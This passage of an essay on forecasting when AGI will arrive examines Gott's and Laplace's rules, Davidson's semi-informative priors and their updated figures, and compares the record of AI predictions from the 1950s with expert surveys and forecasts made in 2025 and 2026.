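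Caves (2008), in a second paper, *Predicting future duration from present age*, shows that the argument fails once the forecaster knows the thing's age. In a large group of dogs chosen without regard to age, about half will be in the first half of their lives, but that doesn't give a particular 12-year-old dog a 50% chance of reaching 24. In 1999 Caves found six dogs over the age of ten through his department's mailing list. For each one he offered to bet Gott $1,000, at two-to-one odds in Gott's favor, that it would not live to twice its age. Gott declined. By 2008 all six had died, so Caves would have won every bet.

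The rule fails for dogs because we know roughly how long dogs live. Caves concludes that the rule gives the best available guess only when nobody can identify a relevant time scale, and that people can identify one for most human projects. AI research has at least two: other ambitious research programs have typically taken decades, and the computing power behind the largest AI models doubles in about half a year.

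2026 is also probably not a random moment in the search. People are much more likely to ask when AGI will arrive while AI is improving quickly. If fast improvement tends to come near the end of such a search, the people asking are more likely to be near the end than Gott assumes.

Both Gott's rule and Laplace's depend heavily on the start date. The chance of AGI within ten years is 12.5% if the search began in 1956, 28% if it began in 2000, 42% if it began with deep learning in 2012, and 83% if it began with the first reasoning models in late 2024. Resetting the start date after every breakthrough can therefore make AGI look imminent, regardless of how much each breakthrough achieved. Sevilla and Erdil warn against using their formula when the period observed is much shorter than the period forecast, which rules out the 2024 start but not the 2012 one.

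### Davidson's four inputs

In his 2021 report, Davidson identifies a more basic flaw. When *N* is zero, Laplace's rule gives a 50% chance of success in the first year. By this rule, the researchers at Dartmouth should have expected a 50% chance of building AGI within a year and a 91% chance within ten. Anyone who knew how long ambitious research usually takes could have seen that these numbers were far too high. Because the rule starts too high, its estimates remain too high even after accounting for the failures.

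Davidson gives a simpler example in a later post, *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession*. The Gherkin, a London office tower, was finished in 2003. Laplace's rule would have given it a 50% chance of collapsing in its first year and about a 5% chance in its twentieth. These estimates are too high because the rule ignores what people already know about buildings. *Rethinking Laplace's Rule of Succession* makes a related objection to treating all values of *p* as equally likely. Many processes rarely succeed, so a value of *p* between 0 and 0.0001 should be less surprising than one between 0.3456 and 0.3457.

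Davidson therefore replaces Laplace's fixed assumptions with four inputs that the forecaster has to choose. The first-trial probability is the chance of success on the first attempt, which reflects how hard the task looked in advance. The number of virtual successes controls how quickly the forecaster loses confidence as failures accumulate. The start date determines which failures count, and the trial definition determines what counts as one attempt, such as a year of research. If the first-trial probability is *f* and there are *v* virtual successes, the chance that the next trial succeeds after *n* failures is

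1/(1/*f* + *n*/*v*)

Laplace's rule is the special case in which *f* is 1/2 and *v* is 1.

Suppose *f* is 1/100. After a hundred failures, one virtual success gives the next trial a 1/200 chance of succeeding. With ten virtual successes the chance is 1/110, which Davidson considers too small a drop after a century of failure. With a tenth of a virtual success it is 1/1,100, which he considers far too large a drop. He prefers to use between 0.5 and 1 virtual successes.

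A low first-trial probability also makes failures less informative. Davidson imagines a traveler who has spent ten dry days in an unfamiliar country. If she initially put the daily chance of rain at 1/2, she should now put it at 1/12. If she initially put it at only 1/50, she should now lower it only to 1/60.

For the same reason, the start date matters much less in this framework. The table compares the chance of AGI within ten years of 2026 under the two approaches, with one virtual success in each.

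| Start of the search | *t*/(*T* + *t*) | First-trial probability of 1/300 |
|---|---|---|
| 1650 | 2.6% | 1.5% |
| 1943 | 10.8% | 2.6% |
| 1956 | 12.5% | 2.6% |
| 2000 | 28% | 3.0% |
| 2012 | 42% | 3.1% |

Moving the start from 1956 to 2012 more than triples the first estimate but raises the second by only about half a percentage point. Much earlier dates lower the estimate, but by less than if every year counted equally, because Davidson gives ancient years less weight. The whole period from 5000 BC to 1956 counts as between 139 and 220 modern years, depending on whether he weights years by world population, economic growth or technological progress.

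### Choosing the first-trial probability

Most of the disagreement is now about one number, which Davidson estimates from four reference classes, or sets of past cases that resemble the search for AGI in some way. A trial here is one calendar year.

| Reference class | First-trial probability | How informative he finds it |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field set out to build | above 1/3,000; perhaps 1/300 to 1/50 | most |
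| Transformative technologies that fields were trying to build in 2020 | below 1/100, perhaps below 1/300 | weakly |
| Past technologies that transformed work and society | below 1/130 | somewhat |
| Well-known mathematical conjectures | about 1/170 | least |

For the first class, Davidson lists 11 successful projects, which took a median of 75 years. The list omits failed projects, so he adjusts for this in his more cautious estimate. The second class is a check against overconfidence. If research fields are pursuing ten transformative technologies and each has a high chance of success, the world should see several such technologies every decade, and it has not. For the third, he assumes that two developments in all of history have been as important as AGI, which is hard to test. The fourth, AI Impacts' study of how long conjectures stay open, has the best data, but he doubts that proving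 a theorem is much like building AGI.

He settles on a range from 1/1,000 to 1/100, with a central value of 1/300. He regards all four arguments as fairly weak and thinks a reasonable person could differ from his figures by a factor of three or more. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), a guide to the framework, also emphasizes that the results depend heavily on this subjective choice of reference classes.

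Davidson calculated a 4% chance of AGI between the end of 2020 and the end of 2036, using a 1956 start, one virtual success and a first-trial probability of 1/300. He then repeated the calculation with trials defined by research effort and by computing power, which gave central estimates of 8% and 15%, respectively. His overall estimate combines all three and reserves some probability for AGI being impossible.

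| | Low case | Central case | High case |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-trial probability | 1/1,000 | 1/300 | 1/100 |
| Weight on calendar years | 50% | 30% | 10% |
| Weight on research effort | 30% | 30% | 40% |
| Weight on computing power | 0% | 30% | 40% |
| Weight on AGI being impossible | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| Chance of AGI by 2036 | 1% | 8% | 18% |
| Chance of AGI by 2100 | 5% | 20% | 35% |

The high case also puts most of its weight on later start dates. These are initial weights, which change as evidence comes in. To explain why, Davidson imagines a button that makes a sound 80% of the time if a hidden coin landed heads, and 1% of the time if it landed tails. If someone presses the button once and hears nothing, the chance of heads falls from 50% to about 17%. In the same way, a method that gave AGI a high chance of arriving by 2020 loses weight to one that gave it a lower chance. Updating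 the weights tends to lower very high estimates toward 5% to 10%, but has little effect on low ones.

### What six more years of failure change

These estimates are six years old, so we can update the simplest one. With one virtual success, the chance of AGI in the next *k* years after *n* failures is *k*/(1/*f* + *n* + *k* − 1). If the first-trial probability *f* is 1/300, the chance of AGI by the end of 2036 was 16/379, or 4.2%, in 2020 and is now 10/379, or 2.6%.

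| First-trial probability | First ten years, from 1956 | By 2036, as seen from 2020 | By 2036, as seen from 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 91% | 20% | 12% |
| 1/100 | 9.2% | 8.9% | 5.6% |
| 1/300 | 3.2% | 4.2% | 2.6% |
| 1/1,000 | 1.0% | 1.5% | 0.9% |

Nearly all of the fall since 2020 comes from the deadline being closer. Over a fixed ten-year period, the chance was 2.68% in 2020 and is 2.64% now, so six more failures have hardly changed it.

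In those six years, the length of task that a leading model can complete on METR's tests rose from nine seconds to as much as 27 hours, and AI systems went from struggling with school arithmetic to proving the Riemann hypothesis. The calculation leaves out this progress because only AGI itself could raise its estimate. It counts 2021 to 2026 as six more years without AGI, which lowers the estimate slightly.

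This year's results in mathematics show how badly a forecast based only on a problem's age can fail. The Riemann hypothesis had been open for 167 years, so the time-invariant rule would have put the chance of a proof within a year at 1/168, or 0.6%. A single surprise is weak evidence against the rule, but AI settled 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in six months, when the historical rates implied less than one. Those rates described well how fast people settled conjectures, but they stopped being relevant when machines learned to settle them. A forecaster could have seen warning signs in AI systems' results on easier mathematics, but not in the age of the problems.

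Davidson left such evidence out on purpose. He asks what someone should believe after going into isolation in 1956 and learning each year only how much effort had gone into AI and whether anyone had built AGI. He intends the answer as a starting point. A forecaster who arrives at 5% can then ask whether everything else we know about AI points to a higher or lower number.

In 2021 he thought that some of it pointed lower, at least for the next few years, because the systems of the time were plainly far from AGI. Ruling out AGI before the end of 2025 reduced his central estimate for 2036 from 8% to 4.6%. That date has now passed without AGI, so 4.6% is the more relevant figure. But the adjustment for visible progress, which was downward in 2021, should probably be upward today.

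Its size should depend on how well anyone can measure the distance to AGI. Davidson accepts that his framework is of little use when better evidence exists. For example, it wouldn't help predict the release of the next iPhone if Apple had already announced a date. The evidence about AGI is less decisive. Time horizons and test scores show clearly that AI is improving, but not how much more improvement is needed, especially in work that a program can't grade.

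The framework counters a common argument for skepticism, that AGI must be far off because people have been trying for seventy years. If the chance of success in the first year is 1/1,000, the chance over ten years is 1.0% at the start of research and 0.9% after seventy years of failure. Almost all of the skepticism comes from the forecaster's initial belief that AGI would be extremely hard. Failure greatly changes the estimate only for people who expected quick success, as many of the field's founders did.

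### Age measured in effort

Measuring the field's age in years gives 1966 and 2026 equal weight, although AI now has vastly more researchers and computers. If the computing power used in AI grows 4.5-fold a year, everything used up to a year ago makes up 1/4.5, or 22%, of the total so far. The other 78% was used in the past year. Half of the total was used in the past five and a half months, which puts the midpoint of AI's seventy-year history, measured by computing power used, in June 2026.

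Treating every operation as an equal trial would be a mistake, however. At that growth rate, the next year will add 3.5 times as much computing as all previous years combined, and *t*/(*T* + *t*) would give a 78% chance of AGI within the year. Before 2010, when computing grew 1.5-fold a year, the same reasoning would have given a 33% chance every year, yet more than fifty years passed without AGI.

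Davidson avoids this by counting percentage increases. One trial is a 1% increase in the total research done so far, or a 1% increase in the computing used for the largest training run. He has no idea whether AGI needs ten times or a billion times the effort made so far, so he treats each further tenfold increase as about equally likely to produce it. Steady exponential growth then produces the same number of trials every year, and faster growth produces more.

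To apply his figure of 1/300 to research effort, Davidson needed a growth rate for a typical field. He used 4.3% a year, the rate at which the effective number of researchers in the United States grew between 1930 and 2014, and assumed that a field growing at that rate gets one ordinary year's worth of trials each year. The number of AI papers had been growing by about 11% a year, so a year of AI research counts as about two and a half ordinary years. This raises the chance of AGI by 2036 from 4% to 8%.

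To include computing power in the forecast, Davidson has to convert it into an equivalent amount of research. An OpenAI analysis found that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a fixed score on ImageNet 44-fold in seven years, or about five and a half halvings, while total AI research roughly doubled. Davidson therefore assumes that one doubling of research is worth about five doublings of computing. This gives a 7% chance of AGI by 2036 if that year's largest training run costs $100 million, and about 12% if it costs $100 billion.

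His overall figure of 15% for computing is higher because he averaged this method with others that compare AI with the brain. One of them gives AGI a 50% chance of arriving by the time a training run uses as much computing as a human brain does in thirty years, which he estimates at 10<sup>24</sup> operations. GPT-4 used about 20 times that amount in 2023 and was not AGI. This does not refute the hypothesis, which gave a 50% chance of that outcome, but the hypothesis should now get somewhat less weight.

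Computing has also grown much faster than Davidson expected. His central case assumed that the largest training run of 2036 would cost $1 billion and that computing would be 100 times cheaper by then, which implies about 6.5 × 10<sup>27</sup> operations. If training runs have kept growing 4.5-fold a year since GPT-4, the largest now use about 6 × 10<sup>27</sup> operations. In that case, the field has already run most of the computing trials he expected by 2036, and has ten years left to add more.

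The table reruns all three measures for the period from now to the end of 2036, using his central assumptions.

| Measure of age | As seen from 2020 | As seen from 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Calendar years | 4% | 2.6% |
| Research effort, growing 11% a year | 8% | 5% |
| Largest training run, growing 4.5-fold a year from now on | 7% to 12% | 12% |
| Largest training run, growing 2.1-fold a year from now on | 7% to 12% | 6% |

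Measuring effort raises the estimate because the coming decade will contain more trials than an average past decade. The largest training run grew tenfold about every three and a half years between 1956 and 2020, and at today's pace it does so every year and a half. The estimate rises no higher than 12% because past growth was also fast, which adds failures to the count.

The 12% estimate is probably too high even on these assumptions. Growth of 4.5-fold a year for ten years would make the largest training run more than three million times larger, and neither budgets nor power supplies can grow that fast for long. If growth slowed to 2.1-fold a year, the chance would be about 6%, still more than twice the calendar estimate.

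### Does a "first trial" mean anything?

When *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* appeared on the forum LessWrong, one reader called the whole framework useless. He argued that AI research has no clear first trial. Nobody at Dartmouth in 1956 made an attempt at AGI that might have worked. Even if there had been a first trial, he argued, we could learn nothing about later trials from its chance of success.

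The first part of this objection has a good answer, because the first-trial probability is a convenient way to describe how long the forecaster expected the whole project to take. With one virtual success, a first-trial probability of 1/300 means a 25% chance of AGI within 100 years of research and a 50% chance within 299. A forecaster can start from either of these estimates without mentioning a first trial. Redefining a trial as a month instead of a year changes 1/300 to about 1/3,600 but leaves the ten-year forecast at 2.6%.

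The second part is harder to dismiss. Researchers build on earlier work, so AGI was surely less likely in 1957 than in 1997, yet the basic model puts the highest chance at the start. Davidson tested versions in which researchers have to complete several steps in order. In these, the yearly chance of success starts near zero, rises for some decades and then slowly declines. When he held the chance of AGI within the first 100 years fixed, these versions gave yearly chances within a factor of two of the basic model's after about fifty years. The results are similar because none of the models assumes anything about how many steps remain, so as far as the forecaster knows, there could be only one left.

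The remaining uncertainty from the shape of the model is about a factor of two, compared with a factor of six between first-trial probabilities of 1/100 and 1/1,000. Someone who thinks AGI resembles the projects on Davidson's list of successes, which have a median of 75 years, should choose a first-trial probability near the top of his range or above it, while someone who thinks AGI is much harder than any of them should choose one near the bottom. Seventy years without AGI is only weak evidence about which of them is right.

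## How past forecasts turned out and what forecasters expect now

Over the past two years, most forecasters have underestimated AI progress. People who bring up AI's seventy-year history often point to the opposite mistake. They argue that experts have promised human-level AI since the 1950s and have always been wrong, so nobody should believe today's experts either.

### Predictions from the 1950s to the 1980s

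Muehlhauser (2016) reviewed old AI forecasts for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy and traced many of the famous ones to their original sources. The table lists six of them, from Herbert Simon, the mathematician I.J. Good, and Marvin Minsky, who co-wrote the Dartmouth proposal.

| Forecaster | Prediction | Due | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simon, 1957 | A computer is world chess champion | 1967 | 1997 |
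| Simon, 1960 | Machines can do any work a man can do | 1980 | Not yet |
| Minsky, 1961 | Machines may surpass people in general intelligence | Within his lifetime | Not by his death in 2016 |
| Good, 1962 | Machines take over the hardest problems of science | 1978 | Not by then |
| Minsky, 1967 | The problem of creating AI is largely solved | Within a generation | Not by the 1990s |
| Good, 1970 | A machine far surpasses any person intellectually | 1984–2004 | Not by then |

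Good revised his forecast over time. He predicted a wait of about 20 years in 1959, 16 years in 1962 and 24 years in 1970. Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala analyzed a larger collection of predictions in 2012 and found that over a third put human-level AI 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made.

Muehlhauser thinks that people exaggerate how extreme this early optimism was. Simon's 1960 prediction comes from a passage about which jobs people would keep. He expected them to go on operating earth-moving equipment and serving customers face to face, because machines would have less of an advantage there. The most extravagant quotation of the period comes from a 1970 article in *Life* magazine, which quotes Minsky as promising a machine with average human intelligence "in from three to eight years". Minsky denied saying it, and others in the field accused the journalist of inventing quotes.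 The article also misnames Alan Turing as "Ronald" and describes a Stanford robot as nearly ready to explore the moon, although it could barely get down a straight corridor.

It is also unclear how many researchers agreed with Simon and Minsky. Most early AI publications contained no prediction about human-level AI, and skeptics had less reason to write one. In the earliest known survey, from 1972, 67 British and American computer scientists estimated when computers would show intelligence at the level of an adult human. About 27% said within 20 years, 32% said 20 to 50 years, and the largest group, 42%, correctly said more than 50.

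After about 1973, researchers mostly stopped making such predictions. Muehlhauser's collection has only three from 1971 to 1992, all based on when computers might match the brain's computing power. The AI boom of the 1980s was mainly about selling expert systems. John McCarthy had reportedly founded Stanford's AI project in 1963 to build a fully intelligent machine within a decade, but in 1977 he told a reporter that it would take "five to 500 years". The record therefore consists of about fifteen years of overconfident predictions, followed by a long period in which experts made few.

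This sample is small and biased. Of the 65 forecasts in the collection, 46 come from three sources: five early AI scientists, 18 members of a close group of futurists who met on mailing lists in the 1990s, and 23 people whom one man interviewed in 2011 and 2012.

The early optimists' reasons are more informative than the dates they predicted. Many thought that a program able to play great chess would contain the general principles of intelligence, which engineers could apply to everything else. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus attacked the methods of the time in 1965, and Muehlhauser finds his criticisms largely correct. Claude Shannon, who had built the maze-solving mouse, wrote in 1963 that he expected no spectacular results from imitating networks of neurons for a decade or two, and he was right. But he warned that "our prophecies, more often than not, are far too conservative", because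 people extend the past in a straight line while technology tends to grow exponentially.

### Forecasts since 2025

Shannon's warning fits the recent record. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored 18 months of forecasts, including his own. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it, and only the leaders of AI companies tended to be too optimistic. Todd's rule of thumb is that what these leaders expected within six months took six to 18 months.

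| Measure | Forecaster | Forecast for the end of 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | Todd | 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd | 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Task length at 80% success on METR's tests | Most forecasters | 3 hours | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters | $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |

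Todd's forecasts on both tests were higher than most but still far too low. He had expected FrontierMath scores to reach 97% in 2030, so the 94% score came more than three years early. Revenue also grew faster than in *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a scenario many readers had dismissed as science fiction. *AI 2027* had the largest AI company earning at an annual rate of $38 billion by September 2026, when Anthropic was earning at a rate of about $65 billion. Progress on other measures was slower than in the scenario, and Todd estimates the overall pace at 70% to 90% of what it described.

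Although these forecasters underestimated some things, most of them, including Todd, correctly expected AI to have little effect on output and employment by now. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* discusses forecasts that overshot and advises forecasters as a group not to change their views much in response.

Prominent public predictions have a worse record. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks 11 of the most prominent, five of which had come due by September. Only the prediction that AI would reach the gold-medal standard at the mathematical olympiad came true. The four that failed were that AI would make radiologists obsolete and that, by the end of 2025, it would write 90% of code, become smarter than any human, and join the workforce as independent agents.

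Five predictions chosen for their prominence can't show how forecasters do in general. Scoring each one as a hit or a miss also leaves out the size of the error. Radiologists are still working years after the predicted deadline, while AI was writing nearly all the code at many companies by September 2026, according to Arvind Narayanan. The coding prediction was less than a year late, which is within Todd's rule of thumb for company leaders.

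### Cotra's forecast of a 24-hour time horizon

On January 14, Ajeya Cotra of METR predicted what METR's 50% time horizon would be at the end of 2026. The best model at the time had a horizon of about five hours, and the long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by December. Cotra set her median higher, at 24 hours, because growth might have sped up. She gave a 60% chance to the range between roughly 15 and 40 hours.

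Seven weeks later, Cotra (2026) wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that this forecast already looked much too low. METR had estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours. The model had solved 14 of the 19 longest software tasks at least once, and outside the tests, agents had written a web browser and a compiler, projects that would take a person weeks or months. She now guessed that time horizons would exceed 100 hours by the end of the year.

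Cotra also suspected that very long tasks are easier than their length suggests. A team can divide a six-month project into parts, while one person has to hold all of a one-hour debugging problem in mind. Similarly, a hundred-question arithmetic test takes an hour but consists of a hundred very short tasks. If most large projects can be divided this way, an agent that can reliably do 80-hour tasks might be able to do projects of any size. She thought this probably wouldn't work completely, since somebody still has to divide up the project well.

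By November, METR's estimate for the best public models had risen to 27 hours. If it doubled every 3.6 months, it would reach about 35 hours by December 31, which is within the range Cotra gave in January and about a third of her revised guess. So far her January forecast is closer than the revised one, though the comparison isn't exact because METR switched to harder tasks in the meantime.

The measurement that prompted the change was also very uncertain. METR's 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. If the horizon had kept doubling every seven months, it would have been a little over six hours by then, which is inside the interval, so what looked like a large jump was compatible with hardly any acceleration. Cotra knew this and relied more on the individual tasks the model had solved.

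### Surveys of AI researchers

Cotra and Todd follow AI closely and publish their views, so they may not be typical. Surveys of researchers cover a much wider group. In an early survey, *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016), the median respondent gave a 50% chance of "high-level machine intelligence" by 2040 to 2050 and a 90% chance by 2075.

The largest survey series is from AI Impacts. Katja Grace has led it four times, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*. The 2022 round had about 700 participants who had published at two leading AI conferences. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) used nearly identical questions and had 2,778 participants, because it added four more publication venues.

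Some participants estimated when machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers, and others estimated the same for every *occupation*. The table shows when the combined forecast for each question reached a 50% probability.

| Survey round | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |

The two rounds were 14 months apart, and ChatGPT came out between them. In that time, the first date moved 13 years earlier and the second moved 48 years earlier.

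The gap between the columns is harder to explain. An occupation is a collection of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation, yet in 2023 the date for occupations was 69 years later than the date for tasks. People may answer differently when they picture a job such as surgeon or teacher than when they picture a list of tasks. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) suggests instead that the question about occupations also requires businesses to adopt the technology, but this is less likely because the survey told participants to think about "feasibility, not adoption".

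A smaller change in wording also affects the answers. Participants asked for the year in which the chance reaches 50% tend to give earlier dates than those asked for the chance by a given year. The answers therefore seem to be rough impressions that people form while filling in the survey. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, combined answers to both questions into one forecast that gives a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. That 55-year span represents opinion better than any single date.

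One forecast from the newest round, in December 2024, has already proved wrong. Todd reports that the more than 1,000 researchers who took part gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve a major open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, which each carry a $1 million prize. By Todd's account, AI solved one of these in September 2026, and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November settled another. The researchers had expected a wait of about 29 years, but it took less than two, so they overestimated the wait by a factor of about 15. In his chess prediction, the classic example of AI hype, Simon underestimated the wait by a factor of four.

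Specialist forecasters did better on this question, though they disagreed widely. In a 2025 survey by the Forecasting Research Institute (summarized in Wladawsky-Berger, 2025), the most optimistic quarter of experts gave AI an 81% chance of solving or substantially helping to solve a Millennium problem by 2040, while the least optimistic quarter gave it 30%. Todd had put the chance of a solution by the end of 2027 at 7%.

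### What forecasters expect now

The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, predicts that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*). By this the group means that a company would do better with only AI researchers than with the best human researchers in the world and no AI. It also gives a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Davidson's method, which uses little more than the record of past failures and effort, gives at most about a 12% chance of AGI over the next ten years.

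They base the change mainly on METR's study of Anthropic, which they think implies that AI has made progress there 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model gave a speedup that large less than a 4% chance by November. Extending the recent trend in AI's research judgment gives a date in the second half of 2027. Extending what Anthropic has published about automating its own research gives late 2027, and extending the productivity gains that staff report gives mid-2028. Adjusting the group's main model to match the 1.7-fold speedup gives February 2027.

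Most of the methods rely on evidence from a single company, so their agreement is less convincing than it seems. If Tadepalli is right that AI caused less than half of Anthropic's acceleration, the 1.7 estimate falls to about 1.4.

The group's dates have also moved back and forth. When *AI 2027* came out in April 2025, the group considered 2027 the most likely year, but lead author Daniel Kokotajlo's median had already moved to 2028, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. Eight months later, AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding another three to five years later, largely because the group now expected less help from AI in the meantime. In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* moved the dates slightly earlier. METR's report then suggested that AI was already helping far more than the group had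 assumed, and the forecast returned to 2027.

Other forecasters expect a slower pace. Early this year, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* found that forecasts from prediction markets and from models based on computing power centered on the 2030s. In the spring, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reported forecasts of when AI would succeed on 80% of eight-hour software tasks. The median expert said 2030, the median superforecaster 2028, and the median member of the public 2037.

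The same survey suggests that forecasts have been too low because experts kept extending an old trend. When it began on April 20, the best model had an 80% horizon of 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. That implies a doubling about every seven months, the rate from 2019 to 2024, although growth had sped up more than a year before the survey. By Todd's dating, a model released that month had already passed three hours.

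People inside the companies expect faster progress. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), signed in July by 1,171 employees of leading AI developers, warns that AI research may soon be automated and asks the US government to support tools for slowing it. In November, Croxton (2026) reported in *‘I was seriously wrong’* that experts thought superintelligent AI could arrive as soon as the following year. Company employees know about unreleased models, but their expectations may be biased because they hear constant talk of rapid progress at work and many own shares.

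The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a pilot study in which forecasters estimated the chance that AI would soon make as much progress in two years as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The median estimate was 20% among AI forecasting experts and 8% among superforecasters. Such progress would require a threefold speedup. METR estimates a speedup of about twofold at Anthropic, with threefold at the top of its range, so a threefold speedup has not clearly happened even at the company with the best evidence for it.

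### Which skeptical arguments have survived 2026?

Some skeptics made definite predictions that turned out to be wrong. In 2022 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said that no text explains what happens to an object on a table when somebody pushes the table, so a language model would never learn it, however powerful it became. GPT-4 gave the right answer within a year. In 2025 skeptics pointed out that the best language model scored only 25% on newly written mathematics problems and the others less than 5%, which they took as a sign that the models mostly repeated patterns from their training. That can't explain how models have proved conjectures that nobody had proved before.

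Skeptics also said then that language models had not significantly sped up any area of science, and that AI would soon slow down as many other technologies have. Language models have since significantly sped up at least one field, mathematics. The predicted slowdown has not happened, although it still could.

An argument about common sense is harder to judge. Princeton CITP's *A Guide to Cutting Through AI Hype*, a discussion between Narayanan and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, includes a story about playing rock-paper-scissors with chatbots. The chatbot agrees to go first, and the person then picks whatever beats its move. Asked why it always lost, the chatbot suggests that the person must be good at reading robot minds. The story is meant to show that these systems can't consider anything beyond their immediate situation. LeCun's example is a reason not to expect any particular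 failure to last. But the broader point, that models lack judgment about context, fits METR's finding that they are still weak at designing evaluations.

The best-supported skeptical argument is that test scores overstate what AI can do at work. Agents at OpenAI reach 80% reliability only on tasks of about 12 minutes, far shorter than METR's tests suggest. Slow economic effects also fit the skeptics' view, but Todd and others who expect AGI soon predicted them too, so they don't count against that forecast.

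The political scientist Karpf (2026), in *A few notes on the state of AI right now*, accepts that AI works but calls the promised AI future vaporware, a product that a company advertises but never delivers. He thinks the word "AI" misleads people. Until about 2022, by his account, people tended to say "machine learning" for what computers could already do and "artificial intelligence" for what they couldn't do yet. Now spam filters, the latest models and imaginary future machines share one name, so the success of existing systems makes the imaginary ones sound closer. His warning is fair, but a forecast that gives a date and a clear definition largely avoids the problem.

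Epoch AI identifies a disagreement about when AGI will arrive that test scores can't settle. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project and the company Mechanize could agree about how fast scores will rise and still expect AGI at different times, because they differ on how much the scores have to do with it. When AI reaches 94% on FrontierMath more than three years earlier than Todd expected, that doesn't contradict a skeptic who says that tests leave out most of what makes a worker useful.

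### Should past errors change today's forecasts?

The failed forecasts of the 1950s and 1960s are a good reason to distrust arguments that generalize from one difficult skill to intelligence as a whole. Simon's generation generalized from chess, a skill they admired. Generalizing now from mathematics to every other kind of work is similar, though better supported, since today's models also write software and forecast events.

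The old failures are much weaker evidence about forecasts that extend a measured trend, because Simon had no series of past results to extend. A short forecast can also be wrong by a large factor and still miss by only a few years. If the AI Futures Project expects a superhuman AI researcher in about a year and underestimates the wait by a factor of four, as Simon did with chess, the researcher will arrive around 2030. Simon's other prediction, that machines would do any work a man can do, allowed 20 years and has still not come true after 66. Forecasts that depend on one missing ability can be wrong by much more than a fixed factor, and nobody can rule out that forecasts about AI research are among them.

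The recent underestimates raise a different problem, one of calibration. Stephanie Chan, who signed *Pacing the Frontier*, wrote that progress surprises her every few months "no matter how often I update my predictions". A well-calibrated forecaster should be surprised about equally often in both directions, so anyone who expects the next surprise to be upward should already have raised their forecast.

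But many of these misses may have a single cause. Todd explains that in early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster trend of 2024 would last, so he often forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one. Suppose the time horizon was one hour in March 2025 and was equally likely to double every seven months or every four. By December 2026 it would be 8 hours in the first case and 38 in the second. A forecaster who chose the midpoint on a logarithmic scale, about 17 hours, would be off by a factor of 2.2 either way. If the faster trend continued, dozens of people who reasoned this way would all be too low, even though each had been reasonable, and their errors would amount to a single shared surprise.

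So the correction depends on what a forecaster has already taken into account. Those who still assume a seven-month doubling, as the median expert did in April, should move to the faster rate, and so should the researchers who expected to wait until 2054 for a major proof. Those who already use the faster rate shouldn't go higher just because past forecasts were too low, since that would count the same surprise twice. Todd says his forecasts became more accurate once he adopted the newer trend at the end of 2025. Cotra's March forecast was well above that trend, but METR's November figure is closer to her first forecast.
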